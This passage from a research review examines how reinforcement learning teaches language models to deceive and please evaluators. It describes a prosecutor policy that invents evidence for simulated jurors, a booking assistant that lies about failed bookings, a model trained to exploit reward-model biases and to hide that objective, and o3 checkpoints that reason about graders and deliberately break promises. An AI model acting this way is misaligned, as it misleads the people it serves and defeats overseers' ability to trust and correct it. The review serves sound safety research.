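where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and the format score rewards the policy for laying out its reasoning and argument correctly. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the defendant was guilty or the evidence was real. The prompt does, however, tell the policy to be honest about what it presents.

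One type of juror is neutral and starts at 0.5. The other is stubborn, starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger open model, plays both. For the stubborn juror, 100 steps of reinforcement learning had these effects on the belief shift (μ₃ − μ₀):

| Policy | Shift before training | Shift after training | Average final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.59 → 0.96 |
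| Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.96 |

The largest possible shift from 0.1 is 0.9, so the trained policies were close to the maximum. They also made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one. An AI auditor counted a claim as fabricated only if it asserted a specific fact, such as a named witness, document or date, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. In a sample of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on whether the policy had used each of 11 forbidden tactics.

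In one Victorian trial, a sailor accused two men of stealing his clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the next round, the policy cited a handwritten confession and surveillance camera footage from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

The jurors were easy to fool with fabricated evidence because their instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence he presented was true. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to obey that rule, but nothing forced the policy to. The stubborn juror doubted how much the evidence proved but not whether it was real, so inventing stronger evidence worked. By the end of training, policies facing the stubborn juror fabricated evidence in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for those facing the neutral one.

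### Honest arguments also worked

Models could also earn a high reward without fabrication. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games in which prompts encouraged a wide range of tactics. They classified 31 persuasion strategies as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, then measured how each was associated with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts.

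The tactics most strongly associated with high final beliefs included misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe. They also included logical appeals and anchoring, which means setting an early reference point for later judgments. High reward therefore didn't require dishonesty, but an honest argument earned no more than an equally effective lie. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any one tactic changed the juror's mind.

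The habits also spread to conversations outside the courtroom. The researchers had the policies, without further training, play a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house (211 games) and a nutritionist advising a patient (28 games). Both policies invented substantially more claims in these roles than they had before training, and Qwen3-8B invented more than twice as many. Williams and colleagues similarly found that a model trained only on action advice also lied about failed bookings.

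### Did the policy know that it was making things up?

A policy might invent a confession knowing it is false, or it might lose track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start of training, step 50 and step 100, and asked the model from each stage whether the claims were true. One version of the question presented the case and its evidence. The other put the model back in its role as prosecutor, at the point just before the fabricated claim, and had the judge demand a truthful answer.

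Any given model could spot fabrications from later in training more easily than earlier ones. But as training went on, the models became worse at recognizing fabrications, and they made more mistakes when returned to the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination and not deliberate deception.

This conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm just by questioning the model. A model trained to defend invented evidence might call it true because it can no longer tell that the evidence is invented, or because it has learned to keep defending it. The errors made outside the prosecutor's role are better evidence of hallucination, since the model was no longer trying to win a case.

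When the researchers added training to recognize fabrications, the models became almost perfect at the task but used about as many misaligned tactics per game as before. This suggests that failing to recognize false claims was not the main reason the models made them.

### What reduced the dishonesty

Telling the policy which tactics were forbidden had a small effect that faded as training continued. In one game, the policy wrote in its reasoning that it would make "no false claims", then cited an invented letter in its argument. The researchers also fine-tuned some policies on 614 honest games played by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. This initially cut the number of misaligned tactics per game by 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but reinforcement learning on belief change alone brought many of them back.

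Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each of the 11 misaligned tactics that the auditor found in a game. Together with instructions about forbidden tactics, 200 steps of this training had the following effects:

| Model and starting point | Misaligned tactics per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
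| Qwen3-4B, honest examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, honest examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining all three measures gave the best balance, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same game. In the sailor's case, a policy trained this way argued aggressively from the real evidence and raised the stubborn juror's belief to 82% by the second round.

The penalty mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating what the juror should believe. Fabrication and misrepresentation were harder to remove. The penalty applies once per kind of tactic, so a policy loses 0.3 whether it invents one fact or six. The same model plays the juror, assigns the penalties and audits the results, so a policy that learned to hide its tactics from the auditor would look more honest than it was. The human review makes this less worrying, since it included games from penalized models, but it covered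 only 30 games.

### How a reward model differs from a simulated person

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is a much less personal audience than these simulated people:

| | Reward model | Simulated user | Simulated juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One answer | A conversation of one or two turns | Three rounds of argument |
| Whose reaction it represents | Many raters combined | Individuals with their own histories | One juror, neutral or stubborn |
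| What the reward measures | How good the answer seems | How satisfied the user is | How likely guilt seems |
| Whether it replies to the policy | No | In two of the four environments | After every round |

A policy that gets one score for a single answer has to guess in advance what will be convincing, whereas the prosecutor could read the juror's objection during their dialogue and invent exactly what was missing. But a longer exchange does not necessarily produce more manipulation. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly.

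A reward model trained on ratings from all the users in the example above, without data on which user gave which rating, would give harmful advice an average score of −0.96. It would therefore discourage that advice for everyone, including the 2% who liked it. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that, with paid raters, the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An exception is when raters write the prompts themselves, because their messages can reveal what they want to hear.

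This protection is only partial, because a reward model can still score responses differently for different users if the prompt describes them, as happens with sycophancy. But the score then reflects what raters think that user should hear, so training would reward indulging a vulnerable user only if the raters approved of it or didn't notice it.

Rewarding a change in belief works in much the same way as rewarding an approved answer. A given type of juror always starts with the same belief, μ₀, so subtracting it doesn't affect which argument earns the highest reward. In effect, the policy is trained to produce the highest final belief, just as RLHF trains it to produce the highest score.

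The important difference is that the juror's score measures whether the juror is convinced, while the reward model's score predicts how a rater would judge the answer. A juror can think an argument clumsy and still be convinced by the confession in it, whereas a rater can reward an answer for its clarity or kindness without changing their mind about anything. The prosecutor is also explicitly instructed to seek a conviction, so we should expect it to become more persuasive, though the researchers did not ask it to be dishonest. In RLHF, developers ask for good answers, so any gain in approval without a gain in accuracy is unintended.

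A simulated person can become more suspicious during a conversation, but training doesn't change the model that plays them. A simulated juror is therefore as exploitable from one game to the next as a frozen reward model.

Instructions can make a simulated listener resist repetition within a conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each listener a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pushed. If the policy repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently resistant to that strategy.

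After each turn, the researchers ask a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions that the policy never sees, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. They subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" for each question and average the results to get B. The reward for turn t is

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If B rises from −0.2 to 0.4, the turn earns 0.3. If the policy annoys the listener and B falls, the turn earns a negative reward. The policy also receives a larger reward at the end of the conversation, which depends mainly on the listener's decision. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best policy trained without the turn-by-turn reward. One of the three questions used to measure belief asks whether the speaker is persuasive, so even this measure is partly a rating of the messages, like those that reward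 models give.

### Which tactics need a person to aim at

Policies made up support for their claims with all three kinds of receiver. The policy in the disputed reading experiment invented quotations for a reward model, the booking assistant invented confirmations, and the prosecutor invented a confession. None of these receivers could check the claims, so a policy can use this tactic without knowing anything about the individual listener.

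Overstatement requires just as little. The trained prosecutor distorted real evidence and claimed near-certain guilt, and the reward models tested earlier preferred confident answers to hedged ones. In both cases, a stronger claim can raise the reward even if the evidence is no stronger.

A policy can learn to target individuals only if it knows something about each listener and different listeners reward different behavior. Learning to pressure a reluctant listener similarly requires a listener with a belief to overcome. The prosecutor learned phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which would make little sense in an answer to someone with no stated opinion. A reward model could still favor pressure if raters liked forceful answers, but it has no opposing belief for the policy to overcome. Ordinary RLHF on single answers is therefore more likely to teach a general style that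 makes answers look right than a strategy for persuading a particular person.

Every receiver in these experiments was a language model, so the results don't show whether these tactics would work on people. What a policy learns about pressure could also depend on how the listener is simulated. Wei and colleagues' juror tended to end up more convinced when the policy told it what to believe, whereas Liu and colleagues' listeners have instructions to resist when someone pushes them. A policy could learn to use pressure on the juror but avoid it with Liu and colleagues' listeners, and neither experiment tested which simulation is more like a real person.

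Liu and colleagues report that their policy also persuaded listener models it had not trained with. Wei and colleagues' safeguards had similar trade-offs when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror. These results make it less likely that the policies had learned only one model's quirks, but different language models can share weaknesses that people don't have.

Real people also have time to discover a lie. A simulated user rates a false booking confirmation before the conversation ends, while a real customer eventually arrives at the restaurant and finds there is no table. But that customer might already have clicked thumbs-up, and training on that click would reward the lie unless the developer also collected the later complaint.

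## Does the trained model represent the evaluator it is pleasing?

The booking assistant earned good ratings for telling users that their failed bookings had succeeded. It may have been repeating a kind of reply that had scored well before, or it may have predicted that the user would be pleased and unable to check. The difference would show only if something changed, such as the raters or what they liked.

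A policy could come to please its evaluator in three ways:

- **Habits:** Training strengthened certain kinds of reply because they scored well. The policy drops a hedge or adds a citation in situations like those where this paid off, and nothing in the network stands for a rater or a score.
- **A general sense of what sounds good:** The policy has learned what people tend to find convincing and applies this to new subjects, without keeping track of who is judging.
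- **A model of the evaluator:** The policy represents whoever or whatever scores it, and its beliefs about what earns a high score affect its answers. It may or may not write this reasoning out.

Training rewards all three equally when they produce the same answers. They make different predictions about a change in the evaluator's tastes:

| What happens | Habits | General sense of what sounds good | Model of the evaluator |
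|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes change, and the policy gets no sign of it | Same answers | Same answers | Same answers |
| Training continues with the new tastes | Each habit changes separately | Related habits change together | One lesson can change many behaviors |
| The policy reads a description of the new tastes | Same answers | Mostly the same answers | Answers follow the description, even if the new taste is absurd |

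Describing new evaluator tastes to the policy is the most useful test, but a helpful assistant might also follow the description, because it treats the evaluator's tastes as a guide to what users want. A good experiment therefore needs cases where the evaluator's tastes conflict with what the user wants.

### The case for habits

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against assuming that a trained model pursues reward. During training, the algorithm uses the score to adjust the network's weights. The model doesn't receive the score as input, and the adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever process inside the network produced them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward consistently without any internal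 concept of reward. They also cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training.

This argument is stronger for language models, because they acquire most of their abilities by predicting text before RLHF begins. RLHF then changes how often the model does things it could already do, and the drift penalty discourages large departures from the original model. A model that can explain how bribery works when asked is not necessarily looking for ways to bribe its raters.

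Some results of heavy optimization also look like habits. The most heavily optimized summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment included tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". A policy predicting a human reader's reaction would be unlikely to write either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy's size made little difference to how it overoptimized, although a larger model should be better at predicting an evaluator. But the models in both studies were small by current standards and probably knew little about how developers train and score language models, so their behavior is weak evidence about later models.

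### Why a capable model might learn to predict its raters

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training a capable model on fallible human feedback favors "playing the training game", her term for working out what will get a high rating and doing that. Raters make systematic mistakes, and when they do, they rate an honest answer lower than the answer they expect. A policy that predicts the raters' judgments therefore scores higher than an honest policy when the raters are wrong, and no lower when they are right.

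Suppose raters hold a false belief about 5 questions in every 100 and recognize the right answer to the rest. An honest policy wins approval on 95 questions, while a policy that predicts the raters' judgments wins it on all 100. A policy could also win approval on the other five by learning to repeat the raters' mistakes, but it would need a separate habit for each misconception. Predicting the raters can also work for misconceptions that were not in the training data, so this strategy should become more useful as the range of tasks grows.

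The argument shows that such a policy would score higher, but not that training will produce it. On 95% of the questions in the example, predicting the raters scores no higher than being right. A general sense of what sounds good might be enough to win most of the remaining 5%, in which case a more elaborate strategy would add little reward.

A robot that starts from nothing has to discover its evaluators' blind spots by accident. A language model, however, has already read a great deal during pretraining about what people get wrong and how to convince them. The absence of threats and bribes in chatbots' answers is also weak evidence against Cotra's argument. A rater wouldn't expect a chatbot to carry out a threat or pay a bribe, so a convincing wrong answer is a better way to earn a high rating.

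### A model that read about its reward model's mistakes

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model of the kind Cotra described to see whether auditors could detect it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they call it a reward-model sycophant, a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows users don't want that.

They first invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and Python code that names variables in an unusual style, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Another language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, blog posts and other documents that presented these biases as established facts. The researchers then continued Claude 3.5 Haiku's pretraining on these documents. The documents described the biases, but this training did not reward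 the model for exploiting them.

They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example answers that exploited them and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had the same 47 biases. They removed examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized those five.

Reading the documents alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the biases. After training on 47 of them, it also exploited the five it had only read about. Habit can't easily explain this, because training never rewarded those five behaviors. A general sense of what sounds good can't explain it either, since few people want chocolate in every recipe.

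In another test, the researchers put several news articles in the prompt and asked a question about one of them, such as how a new solar panel improved on older ones. A different article reported that reward models unexpectedly gave higher scores to answers containing code blocks. The model then put part of its answer about solar panels in a code block, though the question didn't call for one. To check whether it would copy any preference it read about, the researchers also tested biases attributed to other entities. During training, the model became more likely to follow reward models' biases in particular.

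Marks and colleagues installed this objective on purpose, so their experiment shows that a model can have it but doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF produces it. The documents also stated the reward model's biases, whereas a typical policy has to infer them from which answers training strengthens. However, language models may also learn in pretraining that reward models favor length, confidence and agreement, since papers on these biases are public, and this would make the difference smaller.

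The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective. One of the fictional biases was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behavior. Three of four auditing teams still discovered the objective. Those three could inspect the training data, where they found the documents about reward models, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

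Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many biases each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. The resulting model exploited biases they had kept out of the DPO training. A model that had only imitated high-scoring answers did not generalize this way. Perhaps the contrast between high and low scores helped the model identify what the rewarded answers had in common, but the researchers did not establish the reason.

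Sheshadri and colleagues then looked for a sign of this common element inside the network, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The documents described all of these as behaviors that reward models rate highly, and the feature was also active on the documents themselves. They take this as evidence of a common mechanism. But the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text, and they didn't report switching it off to see whether the behaviors stopped.

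Before the concealment training, the model correctly explained why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. It said that the reward models used in its training were biased toward this format and that people did not share the preference. After the concealment training, when asked the same question, it said the format was a helpful way to express probabilities. Training can therefore replace a correct explanation with a pleasant one, so a model's own account of its behavior is poor evidence of whether it represents the evaluator.

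### Reasoning about reward in OpenAI's o3

Researchers have examined the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to find out whether models learn about their evaluators without such deliberate teaching. They used checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. In one scenario, the model had to decide what to tell a safety board and wrote about how to "maximize final reward". In another, it speculated that a program might scan its reply for certain keywords. Such reasoning became more common during training, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. OpenAI also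 measured a narrower category than metagaming, explicit remarks that the scenario was an alignment test. On alignment tests, these rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples.

In a task where the model could falsify safety records, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its environment for a grader (a program that scores its work) more often as training went on.

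Between the late checkpoint and the released model, safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in the record-falsification task. OpenAI acknowledges that in the second task the model may have stopped reasoning this way or may only have stopped writing it down.

A model's reasoning about reward may not affect what it does. In the safety-board scenario, the model wrote more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A better test would be to change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior changes.

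### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran this test on four o3 checkpoints. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, much as Marks and colleagues had done. The documents described what different parties wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

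Their early experiments used documents about only one party's wishes and ran into the weakness described above. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. The researchers therefore gave each model two sets of documents with opposite preferences. In one copy, the grader liked a style and users disliked it. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

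gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

where R₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, R₂ is how often it uses the style when the preferences are reversed, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using logits instead of percentages makes shifts comparable when one behavior is already very common and another is rare.

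The main experiments concerned three harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law that the model had little reason to care about. Testing all six pairs on each choice, in both directions, required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint whichever party opposed it, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming problems but weaker or uncertain on some longer tasks.

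A further experiment pitted honesty against finishing a task. The model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish without that tool. Some copies had read that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others had read the reverse. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

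| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 0.75 logits for the early checkpoint and 4.21 for the late one. This means that believing the grader rewarded finishing instead of honesty doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late one's by about 68. The record-falsification task showed a similar pattern.

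The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it was given any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewarded honesty made broken promises rare. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already represented the grader as rewarding finishing the task.

### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known preferences. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The method also gave sensible results for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests.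 On one coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, which Redwood had independently judged less inclined to cheat.

A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of teaching them through documents, had a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints sided with the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more. The researchers suggest that the late checkpoint more often suspected a test, which made its choices harder to interpret. With GPT-5.5, a newer model, adding one line that hinted at a hidden task turned a preference for the grader into a slight preference against it.

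This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers favor the document method partly because it showed the increase they expected, and they concede that the results from prompts would fit either an increase or no increase. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning. The researchers considered better recall and several other explanations for the growing gap, and concluded that none was enough. All the evidence about growth comes from a single training run, and most of it from short programming tasks.

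*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that during this kind of training, a model increasingly followed hints about reward instead of direct instructions. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of its models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This suppression result is probably the most direct evidence that a trained model can represent its evaluator and use the representation to score well.

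### Were these graders anything like people?

In the o3 experiments, the documents described the grader as an automatic program that scores code, and the capabilities training used rewards of that general kind. Such a grader doesn't predict anyone's approval, and it can't judge whether an answer is kind, confident or persuasive. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whatever it believes earns reward, but they don't show that RLHF teaches a model to represent a human rater.

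RLHF may produce less metagaming. Programming tasks often contain clear signs of what will count, such as a file of tests, and a model can look for more. A request for advice gives no such signs, and the reward model's preferences are harder to state as a rule. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rough ideas of what satisfies users, while in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning it may reason explicitly about graders. Metagaming also seems to be rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns, though this counts only reasoning that the model wrote out and a monitor flagged.

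The same method could test RLHF directly. Researchers could take a model before and after training against a reward model learned from people's comparisons, and teach copies of each that raters reward one style of answer while users want another. If RLHF produces only habits or a general sense of what sounds good, the trained model should favor the raters' style no more than the untrained one does. If RLHF teaches the policy to model its raters, the trained model should favor that style more, as it did with the code grader.

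### Lying and indifference to truth

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit to argue that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. Despite the essay's title, DeVilling compares models trained with RLHF to the bullshitter, because RLHF rewards the appearance of sincerity over accuracy.

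This description fits both habits and a general sense of what sounds good, because neither requires a policy to check whether its answer is true. The policy in the disputed reading experiment came close to literal indifference, since it almost always chose the same letter whichever option was right. But it usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, so its choices may reflect inability rather than indifference.

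The thesis is weaker as a claim about every model trained this way, because it infers a property of the policy from a property of the reward. A reward that does not measure truth can still favor a policy that tracks it. Suppose that raters catch false statements about familiar subjects but not about obscure ones. The highest-scoring policy is then accurate about familiar subjects and produces whatever sounds best about obscure ones. Such a policy has to represent the truth in some cases and distinguish the cases a rater can check from those a rater can't.

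The evidence on what policies represent is mixed. A probe of the programming policy's activations barely separated its misleading programs from correct ones, and the simulated prosecutor often failed to recognize its own fabrications. Both results are compatible with a policy that doesn't consider whether its statements are true. The late o3 checkpoint is a counterexample, whether or not models have beliefs. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected for illustration, its reasoning included a reminder that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a prediction that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and a decision to break its promise, which it described as "explicit deception".

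### Does persuasion need an intention?

The test based on approval and correctness doesn't require intent, because a made-up quotation creates the same false belief whether the policy writes it out of habit or because it expects it to work.

A policy could represent its evaluator and still lack the intention people usually associate with persuasion, which is to make the listener believe something. A reward-seeking policy aims for a high score, and the reader's belief is a means to that score or a side effect. Marks and colleagues' model, for example, put chocolate in recipes to score well with a reward model described in its training data, and no reader needed to be convinced of anything. Such a policy would aim to convince someone only if it represented its score as depending on whether that person finds the answer convincing. None of the experiments described here has shown that ordinary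 RLHF produces such a representation.

Intention matters more for predicting how a policy will behave after developers try to correct it. If a policy invents quotations out of habit, comparisons in which raters check and reject them should weaken the habit. A policy with a model of the evaluator might learn from the same comparisons only that raters now check quotations. It could then start inventing statistics instead, or behave well only where it expects a check. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this concern from their earlier work with OpenAI. In that work, training against covert misbehavior carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.
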